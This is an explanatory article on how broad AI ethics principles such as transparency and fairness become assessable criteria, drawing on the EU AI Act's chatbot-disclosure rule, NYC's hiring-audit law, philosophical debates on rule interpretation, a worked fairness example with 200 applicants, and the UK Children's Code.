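# How to turn broad AI ethics principles into criteria that can be assessed and applied consistently

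## What does it mean to assess an AI system against an ethical principle?

AI ethics principles are short statements of general ethical aims, such as fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability, that artificial intelligence systems and the people who build and run them should meet. Governments, companies, professional societies and campaign groups have written many of them since about 2016. A principle does not itself define what counts as meeting its aim.

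Assessing an AI system against an ethical principle means deciding whether, or how far, the system meets the principle's aim, based on facts that someone else could check. A hospital buying a triage tool and a regulator reviewing a chatbot for teenagers both need to reach a verdict on a specific product, which they can't do from the word "fairness" alone.

### Where the common lists came from

Much of the vocabulary of AI ethics comes from medicine. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, notes that writers on AI drew, often explicitly, on biomedical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had built a widely taught framework on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. In 2018, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed the same four for AI and added "explicability", roughly the demand that people can understand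 how a system works and who answers for it. Ratti thinks explainability is the only principle that looks specific to AI, and that even it reduces to older concerns such as justice and autonomy.

The standard survey of the early lists is Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019). They coded the ethical language in 84 guidance documents and identified eleven principles: transparency (in 73 of the 84 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60), privacy (47), beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). No principle appeared in every document, but the first five each appeared in more than half, and Jobin and her colleagues saw a convergence emerging around those five.

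The documents agreed largely in wording. Nearly all recommended transparency, but they differed on what to disclose: the use of AI, the source code, the data, the system's limitations, who is responsible for it, or who had invested in it. Jobin and colleagues grouped under "justice and fairness" demands as different as unbiased outputs, a right to appeal decisions, and fair access to the benefits of AI. A system could satisfy any one of these and fail the others. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits as a remedy, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. The reviewers also found it unclear how to comply and which principle should take priority when two conflict.

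A follow-up for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents and again found no principle common to all, with sharp disagreement over what to do in practice. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence with ten principles. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that 193 states adopted it, so agreement on principles is now nearly universal among states.

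Reviewers of AI ethics guidelines have counted different numbers of shared principles. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares six reviews. In one, covering 22 documents, the reviewers found convergence on three principles (accountability, privacy and fairness). In another, covering 27, they found ten. The counts differ partly because the reviewers read different sets of documents, but they also had to decide which phrases meant the same thing.

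### From principle to verdict

Assessors cannot observe transparency in a system directly, so they must first break it down into things they can observe. The AI Ethics Impact Group, a mostly German team of computer scientists, philosophers, engineers and social scientists, distinguishes four levels in *From Principles to Practice* (2020): values (here called principles), criteria, indicators and observables. The table also includes the final verdict, and uses one small part of transparency as an example at every step.

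| Level | Meaning | Example: a customer-service chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general ethical aim | Transparency |
| Criterion | A specific requirement derived from the principle | People who interact with an AI system learn that it is one, clearly and no later than the first interaction |
| Indicator | A question or measure that shows how far the system meets the criterion | Does the user learn they are talking to an AI? |
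| Observable | A fact about the system or its documents that an assessor can check | A line above the chat box, visible before the user types, reads "You are interacting with an AI system" |
| Verdict | The assessor's conclusion | The chatbot meets the criterion |

The criterion in this example has been a legal requirement in the European Union since 2 August 2026, under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe much of what assessors should look for. A greeting in which the chatbot mentions that it runs on AI counts, as does a spoken statement at the start of a phone call. A disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions does not count. Neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant", which could mislead people,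 or saying that "this system uses LLMs", which doesn't tell users what they are dealing with. Using these examples, two assessors who open the same chatbot as new users should usually reach the same answer.

Assessors may still disagree about the exception, under which a provider need not give notice if the artificial nature of the interaction is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission wants this read narrowly, to cover only cases where the average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that the interaction is artificial. By its reading, a coding assistant available only to professional developers falls within the exception, but a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not. Many products fall between these examples, and the assessor then has to imagine an audience, estimate how much it knows,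 and decide what would be obvious to it.

If children may use the chatbot, the notice must also be child-friendly, age-appropriate and easy to understand. Each of these terms is itself a general aim, so an assessor who has narrowed "transparency" down to a line of text on a screen must then narrow down "age-appropriate" in the same way.

The AI Ethics Impact Group stresses that no level of the chain follows logically from the one above it. People have to argue for each criterion, indicator and observable, and each choice carries ethical weight. In the group's example for transparency, the criteria concern the origin of the data, the properties of the model and the accessibility of information about both. One indicator is whether the data's origin is documented, with observables graded from comprehensive logging and version control down to no logging. If an assessor instead checked whether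 a chatbot tells its users that it is a machine, the result could be the opposite, because a chatbot can meet either standard without meeting the other.

### Who assesses, and what depends on the verdict

The developer is normally the first to assess a system. Under Article 50, a provider that wants to rely on the "obvious" exception must itself assess and demonstrate that the exception applies. This first assessment determines whether the design changes before launch, and the developer making it would also have to pay for any change.

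Some developers go on to hire a certifier. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs a scheme called CertifAIEd that covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and awards a mark to applicants that qualify. The City of Vienna was the first city to earn it. Holders use the mark to protect their reputation and win trust in the market. Under the scheme's licensing programme, trained assessors do the work, and the company whose product is being assessed pays IEEE an annual fee. Client-funded certification is common, but it gives the certifier a financial reason to keep the client, and a company choosing among certifiers of differing strictness has an obvious reason to prefer the most lenient.

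National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, while the Commission's AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor are responsible for some systems. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from any affected person. A company that fails to comply faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

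Researchers and journalists assess systems from outside, usually without the developer's cooperation. Their verdicts are not binding, but they can start a public debate or prompt an official inquiry. The newest kind of assessor is the model judge, a language model that scores another system, or its outputs, against written criteria. Developers and researchers use model judges when there are too many outputs for people to read, and any of the human assessors above may use the scores in reaching a verdict.

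### Agreeing and being right

Assessments can go wrong in two separate ways, which social scientists call a lack of reliability and a lack of validity. Reliability is consistency. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent assessors give the same case the same verdict, and statisticians have several ways to measure it. Test-retest reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the extent to which a criterion or measure captures the principle it is meant to represent. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people and AI use together, notes that measures can be reliable without being valid.

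Suppose two assessors check the chatbot separately, and both pass it because they find the notice above the chat box. They would agree on a hundred such chatbots. Suppose also that most users, when interviewed afterwards, say they took the chatbot for a human because they have seen so many banners that they no longer read them. The assessors agreed perfectly that the notice was there, but the principle is about whether users know they are talking to an AI. The European Commission warns of such "banner blindness" and asks providers to fit their notices to the context and the audience.

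New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission and publish a "bias audit". *Null Compliance* (2024) instead calls it a disparate impact audit, because it measures only one kind of bias (differences in a tool's results across groups) and only for race and gender. Two competent auditors with the same hiring records should arrive at nearly the same figures, but neither would measure whether the tool screens out applicants because of a disability. An employer whose tool did so could still publish the result as evidence that its software had passed a bias audit.

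The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was also about validity. The news organisation ProPublica alleged that the tool was discriminatory, and its maker, Northpointe, disagreed. As Ratti describes it, one side accused the other of measuring discrimination with the wrong notion of fairness. More careful calculation could not have settled this, because each side could have reproduced the other's figures and still rejected the conclusion.

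Validity is harder to check than reliability. Researchers can test reliability by giving the same case to several assessors and comparing their answers. Testing validity directly would mean comparing those answers with the truth, but *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) observes that abstract concepts have no directly observable and universally agreed score. Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a critique of using AI models as judges, describes several kinds, following the computer scientists Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach. A measure has content validity if it covers all the relevant aspects of the concept, so a check for an AI notice falls short because it covers only a small part of transparency. It has convergent validity if it moves together with other measures of the same concept, which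 researchers might test for the chatbot by comparing inspection results with user interviews. It has predictive validity if it forecasts something observable that should depend on the concept, such as whether users later treat the chatbot's advice as a human expert's.

A measure that is valid in one setting may fail in another, so a notice that researchers have tested on adults needs testing again before anyone relies on it for eight-year-olds. AI researchers often do not gather evidence that their measures are valid. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) criticizes the standard tests that developers use to compare models. It argues that, unlike rulers and scales, these tests measure abstract qualities indirectly, and mostly without a clear definition of the quality or evidence that the test captures it.

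Reliability still matters. If one assessor passes a system and another fails it on the same criterion, either at least one of them has misapplied the criterion or it allows both answers. In both cases, the verdict depends partly on who assesses the system.

### What inconsistent verdicts do

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of that enforcement. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate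 compliance reviews. It is unclear how many of the 17 were actual violations, but such a large gap between two public bodies applying the same law is hard to attribute to a few borderline employers.

Whether an employer in the city is penalized for skipping its audit depends on which of the two readings of the evidence prevails, and job applicants have no say in that. Developers that want to comply have to guess what an assessor will accept, and a design that satisfies the authority in one EU country may draw a fine in another. The European Commission issued its guidelines partly to prevent this, and their stated aims include "consistent" and "uniform" compliance. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

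Finally, buyers need certificates they can compare. The AI Ethics Impact Group proposed a label modelled on the EU's energy label for household appliances, with a separate grade for each of six values, and imagined procurement departments filtering catalogues by grade. That works for refrigerators because any competent laboratory will measure roughly the same electricity consumption. AI marks have multiplied without a common measure. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined an OECD catalogue that in July 2025 listed 938 tools for trustworthy AI, 24 of them trust or quality marks. The marks focus on testing and monitoring a system after it is built, and much less on its design and data.

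Two certificates for "transparency" can therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. The IEEE scheme assesses how an organisation governs ethics while it designs and implements a system, whereas a check under Article 50 covers what users are told. A company with careful committees but a chatbot that informs users poorly could do well on the first and fail the second, and a buyer who saw only the certificates could not tell why.

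## Why does applying a general principle require a value judgement?

A value judgement is a decision about what is good, harmful, fair or important that the facts alone do not settle. If someone could write out each principle in enough detail, assessors could compare a system with the text without making any value judgements. Philosophers of law and ethics have argued since the 1950s about whether this is possible. Several of the best-known contributors think it is not, but they see different obstacles, and a rubric that overcomes one may not overcome the others.

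### Cases nobody foresaw

In a 1958 lecture, which Harvard's *Legal theory* reproduces in part, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but he asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that people could not communicate with a general word unless it had some standard cases that nobody doubts. But the word also has "a penumbra of debatable cases" around this core.

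In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained where the penumbra comes from. General words have what he called an open texture. They clearly cover familiar cases but become uncertain when a new case has only some of the familiar features. The people who write a rule cannot foresee every such case, so they cannot fully settle what they want the rule to achieve. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than drivers' convenience, but had never considered whether it mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. The rule doesn't settle that case, so someone has to decide which matters more, and the decision makes both the rule's aim and the meaning of "vehicle" a little more definite.

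Drafters can add rules of interpretation, but these also use general words that need interpreting, so they reduce the doubt without removing it. Drafters can also fix a word's meaning, for example by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. Hart granted that this makes verdicts predictable, but it also settles future cases "in the dark". A ban on vehicles in the park would then exclude motorised wheelchairs, even though nobody wanted that.

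Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought Hart had conceded too little. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's argument that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles in the park was meant to apply to it.

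If Hart's more modest view is right, assessors can do useful work, because most of the cases they meet are ordinary. The European Commission's examples for AI notices, such as the coding assistant for professional developers and the lifelike robotic pet, are plain cases on either side of an exception. Hart argued that even a standard as vague as a "fair rate" for a public utility has plain cases. A rate that holds the public to ransom is unfair, and so is one so low that nobody would run the service. Between these extremes he saw no uniquely correct answer, only more or less reasonable compromises between conflicting interests.

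### Words with rival uses

Hart's doubts concern borderline uses of a word, but people can also disagree about its core meaning. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, contrasted two disputes about a picture. If two people disagree over whether the painter used oils or tempera, they still agree on what "oils" means and can test the paint. If they disagree over whether the picture is a work of art, testing the paint won't help, because they probably disagree about what "work of art" properly means.

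Gallie explained such disputes with an invented sport, something like skittles, in which the team that plays best is called the champions. There are no points or judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for height, swerve or spin, and each has supporters who sincerely call it the champions. The supporters agree on the facts, since everyone can see how fast and how straight each team bowls, but they rank the parts of good bowling differently, and the game has no rule for deciding which ranking is right.

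Gallie called a concept essentially contested if it describes a valued achievement with several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. People who use the concept must also know that others use it differently, and defend their own use against theirs. Gallie thought "democracy" meets these conditions. Some people use it mainly to mean the power of a majority to remove its government, others the equal chance of all citizens to reach office, and others continuous participation in public life. He found only two main readings of "social justice": that people should receive what their merits earn them, and that everyone who co-operates should receive the necessities of a worthwhile life.

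A sceptic may object that such people are using one word for two things and should give each its own name. Gallie took this objection seriously and added two further conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one: the rivals must all trace their use of it to the same original example or tradition, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what that original achieved. In AI assessment, separate names help up to a point. Auditors can report a "selection rate" and an "error rate" without disagreeing about either. But the disagreement returns when a buyer asks whether the product is fair, because each side wants "fair" to refer to its own measure.

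Gallie described these disputes as "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence", although no argument can end them. He also warned that they may do more harm than good, which may be true for buyers who need certificates they can compare.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call a word "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, as "kind", "cruel" and "manipulative" do. Someone who calls a chatbot manipulative is describing how it gets people to act, and also condemning it. Words like "good" and "wrong" are "thin" because they evaluate a thing but barely describe it.

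The philosopher John McDowell argued that it may be impossible to separate what a moral term describes from the value judgement it expresses, and so to put the description into a rubric that any assessor could apply. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, explains the argument with the example of kindness. Giving a stranger a lift can be kind, and so can keeping quiet about a friend's mistake, or telling another friend about hers. Kind acts need not share any feature that can be described without moral vocabulary and that sets them apart from other acts. Someone who did not already understand kindness could therefore study a long list of kind acts and still fail to recognise the next one. Furlan defends a general version of this claim, the uncodifiability thesis, according to which no finite set of rules fully captures how moral properties depend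 on non-moral facts.

A rubric for manipulation might list countdown timers, messages that play on guilt, and hard-to-find cancel buttons. But a countdown to an auction's real deadline is useful information, and a chatbot could manipulate a lonely user without any of the listed features. An assessor who recognises either case is relying on an understanding of manipulation that the list does not contain.

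Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whom Furlan cites, disputes the thesis. He thinks such arguments rule out only simple generalisations, and that very detailed ones might still succeed. Even if he is right, a rubric has to be short enough for people to use. The thesis also doesn't make judgement arbitrary. Furlan borrows an example from Wittgenstein: people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way, even though no finite set of examples could spell out all that they understand. Assessors with similar training may likewise agree on what is manipulative, although none of them could define it completely.

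### Deducing, weighing and specifying

People can seldom deduce the answer to a particular case from a broad ethical principle. For example, "respect autonomy" does not entail anything definite about a confused patient who refuses a drug. Another approach is to weigh the conflicting principles and follow the weightier one. The philosopher Henry Richardson objected to the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of weighing by intuition, and in 1990 he proposed a third method, which he called specifying norms.

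Specifying a norm means narrowing it by adding clauses about what, where, when, why, how, by whom or to whom. As Furlan explains the definition, anything that fully satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original, and the new clauses must be relevant to the norm and add substance rather than just an exception. For example, respect for autonomy might become a duty to follow the instructions that patients wrote while they were competent, once they no longer are. Turning "transparency" into a criterion about chatbot notices also specifies a norm in this way.

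van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues (2018), in *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation*, go through one of Richardson's own examples. The parents of a severely malformed newborn sincerely want doctors to withhold food and fluids and let the child die. Three norms seem to conflict: it is wrong to kill innocent persons, doctors should respect the reasonable choices of parents, and they should act in the best interests of those in their care. The people deliberating ask what it is about persons that deserves respect, and answer that it is their self-consciousness. They then narrow the first norm to persons who are self-conscious or could become so. If the medical evidence shows that this child almost certainly never could, the norm no longer forbids letting the child die, and the conflict is gone. If there is some prospect of a conscious life, they might narrow the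 second norm instead, so that doctors respect parents' choices only as long as the parents respect the child's rights.

The medical facts matter a great deal, but they do not show that self-consciousness is what makes killing wrong, and many people would reject that claim outright. Richardson's method puts the claim in writing, where others can object to it, which private weighing usually does not do. But the method does not choose between specifications, and Furlan complains that its supporters have yet to explain how to compare them. He also thinks that deciding which norm gives way requires a prior view of which matters more.

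Some bioethicists prefer weighing principles against each other to specifying them more precisely. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) defends weighing as the better method, noting that specification produces a large set of rules. *On value compatibility* (2025) favours specification, using the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines as its example. It lists seven interpretations of equality in health, including equal spending per person, equal access for equal need, and equal health, and observes that only some of them conflict with the other values at stake. Choosing a compatible interpretation avoids the need to weigh, but it can hide a sacrifice, because anyone who drops equal health as the aim has given something up even if they never weighed it against other values. According to *Principlism's Balancing Act*, specifying and weighing both rely on views about what is good and bad for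 people, which seems true of both examples.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2019 that AI developers lack much of what helps doctors apply broad principles. Doctors broadly share an aim, the health of the patient, and owe the patient corresponding duties. Their profession also has a long record of cases, codes and rulings that shows what "do no harm" has required in practice. AI developers work for organisations with many different aims and have no comparable record to consult.

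*What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* points out that Beauchamp and Childress drew their four principles of medical ethics from a common morality that applies to everyone, including engineers. That is a good reason to hold developers to the principles, but it doesn't tell anyone how to apply them. *Toward a Global Bioethics* (2025) explains that, in Beauchamp and Childress's theory, universal norms become useful only when combined with content from particular traditions, including professional guidelines. *Compassionate Principlism* quotes Beauchamp and Childress as writing that no general moral theory has yet produced a fully specified system of norms, even for health care.

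Ratti argues that critics who call principles empty expect them to function as rules. A rule stops further reasoning, whereas people weigh principles against one another. Principles are closer to a constitution, which gives general direction and leaves communities to work out standards for individual cases. His model is the Belmont Report of the late 1970s, which set out three principles for research on human subjects. All parties could accept these principles while disagreeing about how to apply them in particular cases.

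This is a fair defence of principles, but it depends on a community that works out how to apply them, and Mittelstadt doubts that AI has one. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) cites discouraging evidence from a 2018 survey in which software engineering students and professional developers responded to short ethical scenarios. Those who had seen a code of ethics did not answer any of the scenarios significantly differently from those who had not.

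Taddeo and colleagues argue that the choice of auditing tool determines what kind of thing the audit will measure, and that the principles alone are not enough to make this choice. Developers may then choose whichever interpretation of a principle suits them best. To prevent this, Taddeo and colleagues propose having an independent board interpret the principles, with members who include people the system will affect.

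### Where assessors part

Suppose two assessors examine software that ranks job applicants, and one passes it as fair while the other fails it. They may have disagreed at any of six points.

| Point of disagreement | Example | What better wording can do |
|---|---|---|
| What the word means | One takes "fair" to mean equal selection rates, the other equal error rates | State which meaning applies, although some people will still think it the wrong one |
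| Whose interests count | One considers only applicants, the other also people whom the job advertisement never reached | Name the groups to consider, as far as the drafter can foresee them |
| Where the threshold lies | Both find a gap of eight percentage points between groups, and only one finds it tolerable | Set a number |
| How to weigh conflicting values | Data on applicants' disabilities would help to reveal bias but would intrude on their privacy | Rank the values for conflicts that the drafter foresees, and little more |
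| What evidence suffices | One accepts the vendor's test report, the other wants the employer's own records | List the acceptable documents, tests and sample sizes |
| Plain error | One assessor reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet | Prevent some misreadings, but not slips of attention |

Better wording helps most with thresholds and evidence. It can also define a word for one assessment and specify whose interests the assessor must consider. It helps least with weighing values against each other, because they conflict in combinations that drafters do not anticipate. A principle such as the best interests of the child can raise all of these problems in a single case.

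Even when the wording succeeds, the drafter has usually made a value judgement so that each assessor doesn't have to. This makes assessments more consistent, though whether that justifies replacing open standards with precise rules is a separate question. Choosing a threshold of five points rather than ten, for example, is still a value judgement about fairness. Deciding how much evidence to require also involves values. If assessors require more proof before failing a product, more applicants will face biased software in the meantime. If they require more before passing one, vendors of sound products will face delays and extra costs. Plain error is the only item on the list that doesn't depend on values, because an assessor who makes one is mistaken whatever anyone values.

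### An example with 200 applicants

Two assessors can disagree about fairness even when neither has miscalculated, as in the COMPAS dispute. Suppose, for example, that an employer receives applications from 100 people in group A, 50 of whom are qualified, and 100 people in group B, 20 of whom are qualified. The table compares a perfect selector, which accepts every qualified applicant and nobody else, with a selector that accepts 35 people from each group and makes as few mistakes as that allows.

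| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| **Perfect selector:** people accepted | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified people rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 0 | 0 |
| **Equal-numbers selector:** people accepted | 35 | 35 |
| Qualified people rejected | 15 | 0 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 0 | 15 |

The first assessor thinks a fair selector makes errors at the same rate in both groups. She passes the perfect selector, which makes no errors, and fails the other, which rejects 30% of the qualified people in group A (15 of 50) and none in group B. The second assessor thinks a fair selector accepts both groups at the same rate. He fails the perfect selector, which accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B, and passes the other, which accepts 35% of each.

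The employer will make at least 30 mistakes in total if it accepts the same number of people from each group, whatever number it chooses from 20 to 50. At 20 from each, all 30 are qualified people in group A who are rejected. At 50 from each, all 30 are unqualified people in group B who are hired, which harms the employer and perhaps them too. An assessor who has settled on equal selection rates therefore still has to consider who should bear the errors.

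The conflict is general. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of its qualified members whom the selector accepts, and *f* the share of its unqualified members whom it accepts. The group's selection rate is then *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the difference between their selection rates is:

(*t* − *f*) × (*q* of group A − *q* of group B)

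For the perfect selector this is (1 − 0) × (0.5 − 0.2), or 30 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if *t* equals *f*, meaning the selector accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. A lottery does this, so it would satisfy both assessors' measures on average over many draws, but few people would call it a fair way to hire.

Both assessors can defend their measures. The first can point to the 15 qualified people who would have had the job if they had belonged to the other group. The second can ask how the figures of 50 and 20 came about. If the employer's test of who is qualified favours people with expensive schooling, equal error rates will reproduce an old inequality in the new workforce. The assessors can investigate part of this by checking how well the test predicts performance. If it predicts badly, the figures are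 wrong and both assessors should start again. If the test is sound, their remaining disagreement resembles the one between Gallie's two readings of social justice, one based on merit and the other on a share for everyone.

### Justifying a measure in two steps

Even if an assessor reports every measure, somebody still has to decide whether the results are acceptable. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) argues that whoever chooses a measure for an impact assessment (a study of a system's effects on people) must therefore justify it in two steps. The argument relies on a distinction between a concept, such as fairness, and a conception, which is one worked-out understanding of the concept.

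The first step is to choose a conception. Assessors should ask what good it does to have the concept, and then which conception best serves that purpose in the setting at hand. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the main purpose of fairness is to guide how people treat each other in ways that promote harmony and trust. The second step is to turn the conception into something measurable. Assessors divide it into parts, explain why each part belongs, and justify the weight they give it. One conception will often need several measures.

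One example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. The example applies the political philosopher John Rawls's view that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and only once people have fair equality of opportunity. Computer simulations by Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that equalising approval rates can give the disadvantaged group many loans that it cannot repay, and that the defaults can do more harm than the extra credit does good. On Rawls's view, the bank should therefore compare how often each group receives loans that it cannot repay. In medical diagnosis, missing an illness may be the more harmful mistake, in which case the comparison should be how often illnesses are missed in each group.

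The same conception has a different implication for hiring, where equality of opportunity comes first. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take this to require that an applicant's socio-economic background have no effect on the chance of getting the job. Testing for such an effect requires a causal measure. If they are right, both assessors of the 200 applicants still need to measure this effect.

The two philosophers acknowledge a gap in the first step of the bank example. Buijsman's original argument for the measure defended Rawls's conception only by pointing to its influence. The choice of conception matters because a different one can reverse the verdict, as the philosophers' other example, from Baumann and Loi's work on insurance, shows. "Risk solidarity" means that everyone shares the cost of everyone's risks, as in health schemes that charge all members the same premium. "Chance solidarity"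 means that people share costs only with others who face similar risks, as in most car insurance. Suppose that men and women have different accident risks and an insurer charges both the same average premium. This is fair under risk solidarity but unfair under chance solidarity, because the safer group is paying for the other. An assessor applying chance solidarity should instead check whether people who pay equal premiums have equal expected claims.

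Once somebody has chosen between these conceptions, choosing a measure is fairly straightforward. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect the choice of conception to remain difficult in practice, and recommend that assessors state which one they adopted and why. For example, an assessor might write that premiums are fair in the sense that drivers with equal risks pay the same. A regulator who wants cheaper cover for drivers on low incomes could still object, but would know that they disagree with the conception, not the calculation.

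## What must an assessor decide before calling a design age-appropriate?

Age-appropriate design means designing a service to suit the ages, needs and rights of the children likely to use it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), turned this aim into fifteen standards for online services in its Age Appropriate Design Code, also called the Children's Code. An assessor who applies the code still has to decide which of a child's rights a design affects, how bad each effect is, and how much of one right to give up for another.

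### The code and its legal force

The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) is a code for apps, games, websites and connected toys that process personal data and that people under 18 in the UK are likely to use, even if the makers did not intend them for children. Counselling and preventive services are exempt. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO to write the code, which came into force on 2 September 2020 and gave services a year to conform. Californian lawmakers used it as a model for a 2022 act, which an industry group then challenged in court.

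The code explains how existing law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to children. A company that departs from a standard does not automatically break the law, but the regulator and the courts must take the code into account. Serious breaches of the underlying law can bring fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Standard | What it asks of a service |
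|---|---|
| 1. Best interests of the child | Make them a primary consideration in design |
| 2. Data protection impact assessment | Assess and reduce the risks that data use creates for children |
| 3. Age appropriate application | Establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risks, or apply the standards to everyone |
| 4. Transparency | Explain data use briefly, prominently and in language that suits the child's age |
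| 5. Detrimental use of data | Avoid uses that evidence or official advice has shown to harm wellbeing |
| 6. Policies and community standards | Keep to its own published rules |
| 7. Default settings | Start with high privacy, unless there is a compelling reason not to |
| 8. Data minimisation | Collect only what the features that the child knowingly uses require |
| 9. Data sharing | Disclose children's data only for a compelling reason |
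| 10. Geolocation | Keep it off by default, unless there is a compelling reason, and show when it is on |
| 11. Parental controls | Show the child when a parent is monitoring |
| 12. Profiling | Keep it off by default, unless there is a compelling reason, and guard against its harmful effects |
| 13. Nudge techniques | Do not steer children into giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy |
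| 14. Connected toys and devices | Include tools that make conformity possible |
| 15. Online tools | Help children to use their data rights and report concerns |

An assessor can check some of this by opening a new account and looking at the settings. But four of the standards allow exceptions for a "compelling reason", and the first standard is itself a general principle. The ICO describes the standards as flexible and lets each service decide how to meet them.

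The law around the code changed in 2026, but the code itself had not changed by the middle of the year. Stevens & Bolton, a law firm, explains that section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires services to have particular regard to "children's higher protection matters", which largely reflect the code's principles. This duty took effect on 5 February 2026, according to CMS's *UK data protection*. The ICO's *Using children's information* advises that services which already conform to the code are likely to comply with the duty. The ICO updated its general guidance on children's data on 15 May, but revisions to the code were expected only later, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

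The regulator must also write a separate code on AI and automated decisions. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that this code has to cover children's data. In the meantime, anyone assessing a chatbot under the Children's Code is using a text that predates ChatGPT's release.

### What "best interests" means

The code takes its leading principle from Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes children's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning them. The ICO defines these interests as whatever is best for the individual child. But designers choose one default setting for thousands or millions of children, and the best setting for one child may be bad for another.

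Collinson and Persson (2022), in *What does the 'best interests of the child' mean*, looked for a settled meaning of the phrase in the academic literature on children's digital rights. They report little agreement among lawyers, academics or practitioners, either in the abstract or in practice. The works they reviewed named 24 rights in the convention that digital services might affect. Most of these works described or analysed the law, and few argued what it should require. The review covered only publications in English, so it probably leans towards Europe.

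English court rulings on children's privacy offer limited help. As Collinson and Persson explain, the cases typically concern newspapers or broadcasters that published pictures or private facts, and the judges worried about bullying and embarrassment. If a company records what a child confides but shows it to nobody, any harm would be of a different kind.

Collinson and Persson expect companies to defend some designs by arguing that they help most children, even though they harm a minority, or that economic interests outweigh the child's. The regulator would then have to say where the right balance lies. They conclude that the regulator and companies need clear, consistent ways to determine the child's best interests.

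### The assessment, step by step

The ICO's *Quick start guidance* recommends a four-step assessment of children's best interests. The results go into the compulsory data protection impact assessment, but companies may adapt the steps if they can show that they have considered children's interests thoroughly. The table breaks down the third step and shows where each part requires a value judgement.

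| Step | The assessor's task | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand rights | Select the convention rights that the service may affect | Which rights matter enough to include |
| 2. Identify impacts | Work out how the use of data affects each right | What counts as a harm or a benefit |
| 3a. Estimate likelihood | Use evidence to judge how probable each impact is | How much evidence is enough |
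| 3b. Rate severity | Judge how bad each harm would be, and how good each benefit | How guilt, lost sleep or lost privacy compare |
| 3c. Reduce the risks | Take all reasonable measures, then rate what risk remains | How much cost or lost benefit is reasonable |
| 3d. Balance | Compare remaining risks with benefits | How much of one right is worth how much of another |
| 4. Prioritise actions | Plan the changes | Which children's problems to tackle first |

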